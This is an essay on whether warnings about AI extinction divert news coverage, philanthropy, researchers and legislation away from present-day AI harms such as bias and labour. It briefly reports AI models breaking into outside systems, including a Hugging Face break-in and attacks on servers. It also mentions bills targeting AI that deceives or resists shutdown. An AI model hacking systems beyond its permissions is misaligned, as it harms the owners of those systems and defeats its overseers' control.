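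Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots, especially that of the teenager Adam Raine.

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

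Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The threat of nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since it did produce a mass movement. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that in 1983, when the television film *The Day After* frightened Americans, many millions still remembered the Second World War. The explanations are plausible, but the message test could not show which of them apply, and some people may not have believed the message.

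The test also can't show whether extinction warnings displace concern about present harms. It forces people to choose between themes, so one can rise only if another falls. Campaigners can learn from it which message wins, but not whether hearing about extinction makes someone less willing to sign a petition about jobs. Still, so few people searched for extinction risk that the subject is unlikely to have used up the public's interest in AI.

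That may be changing. The test took place nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face gave people a real event to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in June 2025 that people in five countries ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. By October 2026, Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than climate change, according to a Chapman University survey described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), though those fears are much closer to present-day concerns than to extinction.

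### The public agenda

A critic can accept all of this and reply that extinction warnings still compete with present harms for space in the news and at policy summits. People can worry about extinction, bias and their jobs at the same time, but front pages and summit programs have room for only a few topics. Communication researchers call the process that selects those topics agenda-setting, and it can leave out a harm that most of the public cares about.

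This is the critics' best reply, and the history of AI safety supports it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Safety advocates turned to social media videos only recently. If their earlier work diverted anyone, it was probably officials, academics and editors, whom a survey of ordinary Americans would not capture. Critics have cases like the British summit in mind.

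*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms. The review says the result leaves open whether the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

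Making this reply means giving up Jecker and colleagues' claim that headlines about annihilation lead people to pay less attention to immediate threats, since the experiments are evidence against it. The news counts are also a problem for the reply, because the news is a large part of the public agenda and existential risk appeared in about one in fourteen articles on AI's harms.

A better test would measure the substitution rate for news space. Suppose an outlet would normally run *N* stories about present-day harms in the month after a major extinction warning, but runs *A* of them, along with *X* additional stories about extinction. The substitution rate is then

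*s* = (*N* − *A*) / *X*.

If a newspaper runs 30 stories about extinction and, as a result, runs 34 stories about bias, surveillance and working conditions instead of 40, it loses six stories about present-day harms for 30 about extinction, a rate of 20%. A negative rate would mean that the extinction warnings increased coverage of present-day harms.

Estimating *N* is the hard part because nobody can observe the same month without the warning. Researchers could estimate it from the same outlet's coverage in earlier months, but other AI news also affects coverage. Coxon, for example, resigned during a run of reports about AI break-ins, which would have changed the coverage anyway. A more reliable method would be to recruit several dozen newsrooms and randomly choose the weeks in which each one runs a prominent story about extinction. Researchers would then count the other stories the newsrooms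 published and check whether local officials started talking about different things. They would need to continue for months to distinguish stories that editors delayed, such as a report of a wrongful arrest held for a week, from stories that editors never assigned.

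## Whether money and researchers are diverted

Money is easier to count than news coverage, because most large foundations publish at least some of their grants. Donors now give far more to AI safety than to work on present-day harms. But the gap alone doesn't show that donors diverted money from that work, because they might otherwise have spent it on something else.

### Donations to AI safety

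Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and still gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

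Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Coefficient. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. The 2026 total is probably too high. It counts some money twice, as when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes its own grants, and some entries are only targets. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and the $100 million for the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic also covers animal welfare. But the list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

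Much of this money pays for work on present systems. The bulletin's forecast includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, for a program whose subjects include cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Tallinn's priorities as a donor include liability laws and labeling requirements, which many AI ethics researchers would support. Counting the whole $1.85 billion as spending on extinction risk is therefore an exaggeration, though nobody seems to have worked out by how much.

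Government spending is harder to add up. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a task force with an initial £100 million, and Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for its own institute. The British institute also runs an alignment research fund of more than £27 million, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. These sums are small beside Coefficient's, and not all of this money goes to extinction risk either, because the institutes also test whether current models help people carry out cyberattacks.

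### Donations to work on present-day harms

In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years, the best-known figure on the other side. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* describes the goal as giving people a stake in AI's future. The commitment averages $100 million a year. The AI safety funders on Manifund's list gave almost six times that in 2025 and expected to give more than 18 times as much in 2026.

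Humanity AI covers much more than AI ethics. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit $500 million to curb AI developers' influence*, Humanity AI's members must fund at least one of five areas: democracy, education, artists, work or personal security. A foundation could do so without funding any research on biased algorithms. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) invited American nonprofits to apply for $10 million in grants for community-led projects on education, labor and culture. A group of tenants fighting a landlord's screening software might not fit easily into any of those categories, although the call welcomes efforts to "challenge AI that doesn’t serve communities".

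The $500 million isn't a single fund, either. Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* reports that the members make some grants jointly and others on their own with advice from the group. The total may therefore include grants they would have made anyway. *Humanity AI's First $18M*, a blog post from Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, lists the first joint grants as the $10 million for the open call, $3 million for a civics program and twelve grants of $500,000 each. Causeartist's *Humanity AI awards $18M to shape AI for the public good* counts nine of these smaller grants, which fits the $18 million total better.

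One of the nine grants went to DAIR, Gebru's institute, and another to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. AI Now also received an early grant of $2 million, according to Granted AI. Coefficient's grant to Resolution was 320 times as large as the one to DAIR.

AI ethics also gets money from sources other than Humanity AI. Universities pay professors who study it, some companies employ their own researchers, and Ford and Omidyar were funding work on technology and society before the coalition existed. There seems to be no public total for this funding. But even if the total were three times Humanity AI's yearly budget, the AI safety funders would still expect to give about six times as much in 2026. Gebru was right that AI ethics has much less money than AI safety, even without counting the investments in Anthropic that she included in 2022.

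Both fields are tiny compared with the AI industry. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market. A company's value is different from annual investment, but investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, more than 13 times what AI safety donors expected to give in 2026.

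### Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 could greatly increase these donations, but most of the money had not arrived when Pollard wrote three days later. The company's seven cofounders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, or about 60 times what the funders on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026. The pledges are apparently not legally binding, and the cofounders could spread the gifts over decades and many causes. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

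Coefficient Giving says it is already expanding, partly so that organizations will be ready to use a wave of new donations. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the group's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. That projection covers all causes, and AI safety may get only a small part of the money.

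Some donations began before the listing. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, and that the cost was large enough to appear in the figures it gave prospective investors.

Some of the new money may go to present-day harms. In October Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund if stockholders approved. At the listing price, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives job disruption as an example of what the fund might address, and notes that the company has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing the problem. That $200 million is two fifths of what Humanity AI has promised in total. But Anthropic will wholly own the fund, so a company that sells software to automate office work would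 decide which displaced workers to help. The example of job disruption also doesn't cover people who label data or people whom police wrongly arrest.

Some critics also worry about the listing for reasons unrelated to diversion. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that it made many effective altruists and sympathizers very rich. A small group of donors could gain too much influence over AI research even if their funding took no money from other work.

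### What a low substitution rate would cost

At a substitution rate of 5%, a $10 million gift to work on existential risk directly diverts $0.5 million from AI ethics. Even a low rate could matter because AI safety has become so much larger than AI ethics. The table shows the amount diverted at three possible rates, for the $10 million gift and for the $1.85 billion total of Manifund's list for 2026.

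| Substitution rate | Loss to AI ethics from a $10 million gift | Loss to AI ethics from $1.85 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1 million | $18.5 million |
| 5% | $0.5 million | $92.5 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $370 million |

If 5% of AI safety money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics, AI ethics would lose almost as much each year as Humanity AI plans to spend. Defenders of AI safety therefore can't dismiss the complaint just by arguing that most of the money would have gone elsewhere. But nobody has measured the share, and it could be well below 1%.

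### What the donors would fund instead

The best available evidence on diversion is what these donors fund besides AI safety. For Coefficient Giving, the most obvious alternative is global health. It recently announced its largest grant ever, $276 million together with the charity evaluator GiveWell, to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It also plans to give the same charity the shares it acquires by investing in AI and biosecurity companies, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Manifund explains that this keeps Coefficient from having a financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect.

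Other AI safety donors have similar interests. Macroscopic gives to animal welfare, and Longview has a fund for nuclear weapons policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving, held separate grant rounds in 2026 for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The nonprofits hoping for gifts from Anthropic's employees work on causes "from global health to animal welfare", in Pollard's words. AI ethics is not among these causes, which suggests that most of these donors would not have given it much even if they had not funded AI safety.

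But what a donor funds alongside AI safety may differ from what the same donor would fund instead of it. Someone who thinks AI will change everything but no longer believes it could kill everyone might still want to spend money on AI, and would then more naturally choose bias audits than bed nets. Coefficient itself has offered between $10 million and $30 million for work on AI's risks and benefits for people in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, which supports AI safety, also gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits that are exploring uses of AI, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). These grants make a substitution rate of zero hard to believe, although what they fund is not quite AI ethics.

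The rate of diversion probably varies a lot between donors. Schmidt Sciences, the research foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funds academic work on AI and several other sciences. If it dropped AI safety, it might well give some of the money to computer scientists who study fairness. Government science agencies might well do the same. They give far less to AI safety than Coefficient does, but each dollar they give may displace more AI ethics research than a dollar from Coefficient.

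The distraction argument also depends on money being limited, which it is, but the total has been growing. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, and in 2026 it planned to spend much more on global health and farm animals as well as AI safety. The other causes did not have to shrink to make room for AI safety, though they might have grown even faster without it.

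Coefficient is now shorter of staff than of money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff explain that they would have liked to keep an open call for proposals running, but closed it because they needed the time to look for people to start new organizations. This is one of the few documented cases of diversion in the dispute, but it was from one kind of AI safety work to another. Even with plenty of money, Coefficient's staff may not have time to consider a proposal on facial recognition.

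A crash in AI stocks would be a rough test of whether AI safety diverts money from AI ethics. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost most of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the companies' employees have much of their wealth tied up in AI. If AI safety grants fell sharply after such a crash and money for AI ethics rose, the critics would have some support. However, a crash that deep might also hurt the foundations behind Humanity AI, which would make the result harder to interpret.

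### Jobs, professorships and conference programs

Researchers can move between fields without any donor changing causes, so diversion of people has to be looked at separately.

BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, according to Manifund. It offers up to $200,000 to someone who wants to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Whether this diverts anyone from AI ethics depends on what the recipients were doing before. Coefficient Giving is trying to get employees of leading AI companies to start safety organizations. It also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few of those mathematicians would otherwise have been studying present-day harms such as biased loan decisions.

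Recruitment may divert students from work on present-day harms. The imaginary student whom Ahmed and colleagues describe wanted to work ethically, and she might have ended up documenting wrongful arrests if another group had recruited on her campus. BlueDot could learn a lot about how often this happens by asking its applicants what they would do without a grant. Some would exaggerate to improve their chances, but asking after the decision would avoid most of that problem.

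AI companies probably compete with both fields for researchers more than the fields compete with each other. Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for talented people. An AI ethics group that depends on a single $500,000 grant can hardly do the same.

**University posts.** A department with one vacancy can't hire both a specialist in scalable oversight and a specialist in algorithmic fairness. Grants may decide which one it hires, because universities like to hire people who can bring in money. Schmidt Sciences and its partners offered up to $1 million for a project on the safety of systems with several AI agents. Humanity AI's open call favors community-led projects, and grants for those will rarely pay for a professor's laboratory. This gives departments a reason to prefer the AI safety candidate, but nobody seems to have counted how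 often they do. Even a small effect could last a long time, since a professor may stay for thirty years and train dozens of students.

AI safety and AI ethics together accounted for 6,442 of the 102,329 papers (6.3%) at the twelve conferences that Roytburg and Miller examined. An organizer who wanted more papers on extinction could easily make room for them among the other 93.7%. Keynotes and sponsored workshops are much scarcer, so a rich donor could have more influence over them, as Gebru argued about Bankman-Fried's prizes.

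Donors can also fund venues for both AI safety and AI ethics. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 grants included $1.95 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference is open to both fields. Roytburg and Miller presented their study there, though they complain that even this conference's call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks.

### Six years of papers

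The study covers papers from 2020 to 2025. Roytburg and Miller wrote one list of 114 terms typical of AI safety and another of 102 terms typical of AI ethics. They kept papers that contained at least one of these terms, then had a language model remove papers that did not belong. A paper whose terms all came from one list counted as purely safety or purely ethics.

The papers split almost evenly, with 2,959 purely on ethics, 2,874 purely on safety and 609 that mixed the two. This contrasts sharply with the funding. A field can evidently produce many papers without Coefficient's support, perhaps because universities and companies pay the researchers' salaries.

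The combined number of papers grew quickly:

| Year | Papers on AI safety, AI ethics or both |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 510 |
| 2021 | 667 |
| 2022 | 938 |
| 2023 | 1,181 |
| 2024 | 1,871 |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 1,275 |

The drop in 2025 is misleading because NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, had not yet published their official proceedings. Growth rose from 26% in 2023 to 58% in 2024, so the extinction warnings of spring 2023 did not stop the two fields as a whole from expanding.

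These yearly totals don't show how fast each field grew. AI safety could account for most of the increase while AI ethics didn't grow. The nearly even split over six years makes a collapse of AI ethics unlikely but doesn't rule out a slowdown toward the end. Roytburg and Miller have published their data, so anyone can check by counting the papers for each field and year.

If both fields did grow, that would be evidence against outright displacement, in which AI safety expands by taking researchers and conference places that AI ethics already had. But AI ethics could still have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. For example, it might have gone from 200 papers a year to 600, when it would have reached 700 if nobody had worried about extinction. A graph of published papers would show that the field had tripled, but not that it had lost 100 papers a year.

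The boom in AI makes it harder to judge whether AI safety diverts resources from AI ethics. Conferences expanded and more students wanted to study language models, which would have helped both fields even if they were competing. Researchers could compare universities that received a large AI safety grant with similar universities that applied for one and narrowly missed out. If the winners later produced fewer AI ethics papers, the grants probably diverted researchers from that field.

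"Safety" is also much broader in this study than existential risk. It includes work on security and on how well models handle unfamiliar data, and one of the twelve conferences is devoted to secure and trustworthy machine learning. A paper on keeping a bank's chatbot from leaking customer data could count as safety even though it has nothing to do with extinction, so the number of papers on existential risk is well below 2,874. But the study leaves out preprints, forum posts and journals, so it misses work from both fields.

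### How separate the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. Diversion would be easy if the two fields shared most of their people, because researchers could quickly switch from a project on bias to one on deception. Roytburg and Miller also measured how closely researchers are linked through shared papers. Within five links, 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. The fields are separate, but 16.9% is not dramatically lower than chance.

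Their warning that cooperation depends on a few people needs a similar correction. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, but with random labels the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this dependence therefore reflects how researchers collaborate in general rather than hostility between AI safety and AI ethics.

The separation suggests that few established researchers switch sides. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, because the network covers only authors with at least two relevant papers. The people most likely to be diverted are the 2,328 authors in the network whose work touches both fields. They already know enough to work in either, and a large grant could change how they divide their time. Someone could use the published data to check whether those who joined well-funded AI safety projects later wrote fewer papers on AI ethics.

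## Whether lawmakers' effort is diverted

A legislature may take up a subject only once in a decade, so if talk of extinction keeps measures on bias or surveillance out of a law, the people affected could wait a long time for another chance. The tech journalist Paris Marx raised this worry in an October 2026 interview with Goodman (2026), *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, arguing that a mix of science fiction and delusion distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

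Every law leaves something out, so an omission alone is weak evidence of diversion. A critic also has to show that lawmakers would probably have included the missing measure if nobody had been talking about extinction. This is hard because bills on bias have other opponents, including the companies that would have to obey them.

### A British summit and an American order

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the critics' best example. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it about a week after the one-sentence extinction statement, and most of its roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. Two days before it opened, more than 100 unions, charities and other critics, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, published an open letter calling it a missed opportunity. They objected that the summit shut out the people AI affects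 most and gave too much attention to remote dangers from systems whose makers were trying to shape the rules. They wanted governments to discuss people who lose a job because of an algorithm's decision or are refused a loan because of their postcode.

The letter was right about the agenda, which the organizers chose because they were worried about the most advanced AI. It is less clear that the summit took anything away from work on bias. Without the warnings, Sunak probably would not have held an AI summit. His government had also decided against a new AI law before the extinction statement appeared. A policy paper in March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, and a data bill then before Parliament would have loosened the limits on decisions that software makes alone. The government defended both as good for business.

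The summit took officials' time, some of which might have gone to helping those regulators. It also gave critics an audience. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, used her trip to ask whether it isn't "existential for him" when a faulty algorithm cancels an old man's health coverage. Later summits in the series, in Paris and New Delhi, had much broader agendas, so fear of extinction helped create a forum that people with other concerns could use.

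On the day the letter appeared, President Biden signed an executive order that addressed both sets of concerns. It required companies to report their safety tests of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a threshold that no known model had yet crossed. It also directed agencies to address discrimination in areas such as housing and public benefits. The housing department later issued guidance on software that landlords use to screen tenants.

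An executive order can't create a new right to sue, so people harmed by AI didn't gain one. But the warnings of that spring evidently didn't keep provisions on bias out of the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending both the civil rights provisions and the reporting rule for the largest models. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes the reversal as part of the administration's hands-off stance from the start. Extinction talk is a poor explanation for the loss of the civil rights provisions, because the same decision ended the reporting rule.

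### What SB 1047 crowded out

Hanna gives a more specific example in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), the podcast episode about Senator Sanders's panel. She said policymaking on extinction was "taking all the other oxygen out of the room", and pointed to SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In her view, the bill shut out policy on discrimination, labor protections, copyright and data transparency.

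SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued over disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. It didn't address discrimination or working conditions.

Several other bills, covering data transparency, part of the copyright question and one kind of labor protection, became law in the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047. One, which he signed the day before the veto, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted work. Two others, which the actors' union had wanted, protect performers from unauthorized digital copies of themselves. Newsom also signed laws on sexual and election deepfakes.

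Discrimination is the exception. A bill to make companies assess their automated decision tools for bias failed when its author shelved it at the end of the session. By then, amendments had narrowed it to employment decisions, and business groups had fought it. Their opposition is enough to explain the failure, though SB 1047 may also have hurt the bill's chances. The fight over SB 1047 peaked during the same weeks, and a civil rights group with two lobbyists in Sacramento can't work on every bill. Someone could check this by asking those groups how they divided their time that August.

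In his veto message, Newsom raised a criticism that AI ethics researchers often make. He said SB 1047 covered models based on their size, regardless of whether anyone used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

Newsom's decisions in 2025 provide a second test. In September he signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he signed a law on companion chatbots that includes protections for children. He also vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone. Workers lost a protection that Hanna would have wanted, but Newsom's stated reasons were that the bill's requirements were too broad and would burden businesses.

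### When "safety" became "security"

Britain's government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is unusually direct evidence of an official body setting aside work on bias.

Ministers gave national security as their reason for dropping bias. Critics can still argue that extinction talk made bias easier to drop, because research on loss of control continued after the renaming. On this argument, an institute founded to study the most severe dangers can easily treat a runaway model as a security problem, while a biased loan decision never looks severe enough.

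The American case gives the critics less support. In March 2025 Wired reported that the government had removed references to both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to partners of its AI Safety Institute, and had asked them to work on "ideological bias" instead. The administration has since renamed the institute twice, and its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, omits the word "safety". Trump's July 2025 order against what he called "woke AI" in government treats many efforts to correct bias as a form of bias. Officials who hold that view would oppose those efforts even if nobody feared extinction.

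State laws on bias faced a further threat that December. Congress can override a conflicting state law by passing its own, a power called preemption, which 99% Invisible's *Constitution Breakdown #9* explains. A president can't do this alone, so Trump told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. The order criticized Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which legislators had already postponed under pressure from industry. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, write that the order served lobbyists who wanted to avoid any constraints, at the expense of advocates who had spent years pushing for state rules. (This Sanders is Nathan, Schneier's co-author, rather than the senator.)

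The administration's other main argument is competition with China. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Earlier that month he had called fear of an AI takeover a hoax, so a politician can believe that AI will be enormously powerful without fearing it. Years of warnings may have helped teach officials to think of AI as a superweapon, as a critic might argue, but the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and before the best-known warnings.

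If talk of extinction took bias off the agenda, critics could get it back on by persuading people to worry less about extinction. That would do little to change the agenda if the cause is industry pressure or rivalry with China.

### Sanders's panel on extinction

In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career on labor and inequality, hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. The speakers were Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger, and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Sanders compared the industry to a runaway train and called for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

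Hanna's main complaint was that Sanders mentioned data centers and labor only in asides and spent most of the event on extinction. Maréchal thought Sanders had accepted the story "hook, line, and sinker". She found the comparison with nuclear weapons especially strange, because nuclear weapons exist, governments have tested them, and nobody discusses them as if they made their own decisions. She argued that Sanders's panel blamed an imaginary machine and overlooked the people who build, sell and profit from AI.

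Bender added that in nuclear treaties governments make promises about their own conduct, whereas an AI treaty would concern private companies. That difference is real, but treaties can still require governments to regulate companies. The treaty banning chemical weapons makes governments police private chemical plants, and the treaty protecting the ozone layer made them phase out products that private companies sold.

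Sanders thought his subject was the neglected one. He told the panel that there had been "no serious discussions" of the threat in the Senate. Bender replied that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had devoted one of his nine AI forums in 2023 to it. Her example corrects Sanders, but it also undermines Hanna's remark about oxygen, because the other forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Schumer and his colleagues then published a plan whose best-known proposal was $32 billion a year for AI research and development, which critics of both kinds could see as a win for industry.

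Sanders himself took up extinction without giving up economic issues. A few weeks before the panel, Maréchal went to his press conference with nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers, and thought it was very good apart from a few phrases. In June he introduced a bill to tax the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a public wealth fund (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). No one outside his office can know whether his staff would have written more labor bills if he had not taken up extinction.

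Maréchal has a broader explanation for why progressives listen to people who fear extinction. She said effective altruists were pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, and she accused progressives of assuming that anyone who fights the tech right must be a friend. Colleagues at progressive nonprofits had told her to work with them because the policies that reduce discrimination would also reduce existential risk. She answered that this was impossible because the risk was made up.

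If she is right about the risk, her colleagues are wrong about extinction. Their argument could still be good politics, because outside inspections can expose discrimination even if senators voted for them out of fear of a risk that doesn't exist. The danger for progressives is that the final bill might contain only the measures on extinction.

### A ban and a voluntary accord

Sanders's next big AI bill did turn out that way. He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would:

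- ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system, with prison terms of up to 20 years,
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules,
- have that department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and
- make an international ban a goal of American foreign policy.

Developers would also have to submit their plans in advance and get approval before releasing a model, Roll Call reported. The bill would ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions.

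None of the measures in the summary deals with bias, pay or surveillance. Extinction talk plainly shaped this bill, but it probably didn't displace those subjects, because without it there would most likely have been no such bill. The omissions would do more damage if the bill used up the only chance to pass an AI law, but it had poor prospects in a Republican Congress. Even an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously did not endorse the ban.

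The bill's ban on superintelligence would also push companies toward building AI for well-defined tasks, as the critics Gebru and Torres recommend, although Gebru rejects the reasons for the ban.

The White House took nearly the opposite approach six days later. Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and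 said the companies should police themselves.

Those controls don't cover bias, labor or surveillance. But the hacking clause followed a summer in which several of the signatories' models had broken into outside systems, and those break-ins are a simpler explanation for the accord than fear of extinction. The administration is also hostile to rules about bias, so it is hard to imagine an accord that included them.

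People who fear extinction didn't get what they wanted, either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished. The week before, Casar had objected to voluntary commitments, saying that no other industry works this way. According to Mascellino, the signatories agreed only that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

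### Gebru's argument about liability

Two days after the signing, Gebru told Democracy Now! that AI executives were promoting self-policing to avoid liability under existing law. She argued that executives who call their products superintelligent can escape the rules for ordinary faulty products and help write new rules.

The accord supports part of this. Executives had warned about superintelligence, and the government responded by praising their "self-policing". However, the accord doesn't shield anyone from a lawsuit, and it may help the people suing. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these agree with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If a company promises outside audits and then skips them, a prosecutor could use the broken promise as evidence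 against it.

Talk of extinction can also increase a company's legal exposure. Negligence cases often depend on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", and that it might deploy models whose behavior it could not adequately verify. It had a legal reason to disclose these risks, because shareholders can sue a company that conceals them. But someone whose server Claude has attacked could quote the same sentences in court to argue that Anthropic could have foreseen the harm.

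So far, AI companies have defended themselves in lawsuits as sellers of ordinary products would, without appealing to superintelligence. When the parents of the teenager Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company blamed misuse of ChatGPT. In a similar case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words.

The best evidence for Gebru's view is an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, as Wired reported in April 2026. The bill would protect developers from liability for catastrophes caused by their most advanced models, such as the deaths of 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI was trying to turn a discussion of catastrophe into legal protection. But the protection would apply only to catastrophes, so a person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm could still sue. Anthropic opposed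 the bill.

A proposal from Google fits Gebru's argument in a different way. Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the company's plan for an industry-based body to govern the most advanced models under a federal agency's supervision, much as the brokerage industry's own regulator works under federal oversight. Existing law would apply to less capable systems already in wide use. The industry would have a large part in regulating its newest products, as Gebru predicts, but it would still be subject to existing law for the products that are hurting people now, unless it got those classified as advanced too.

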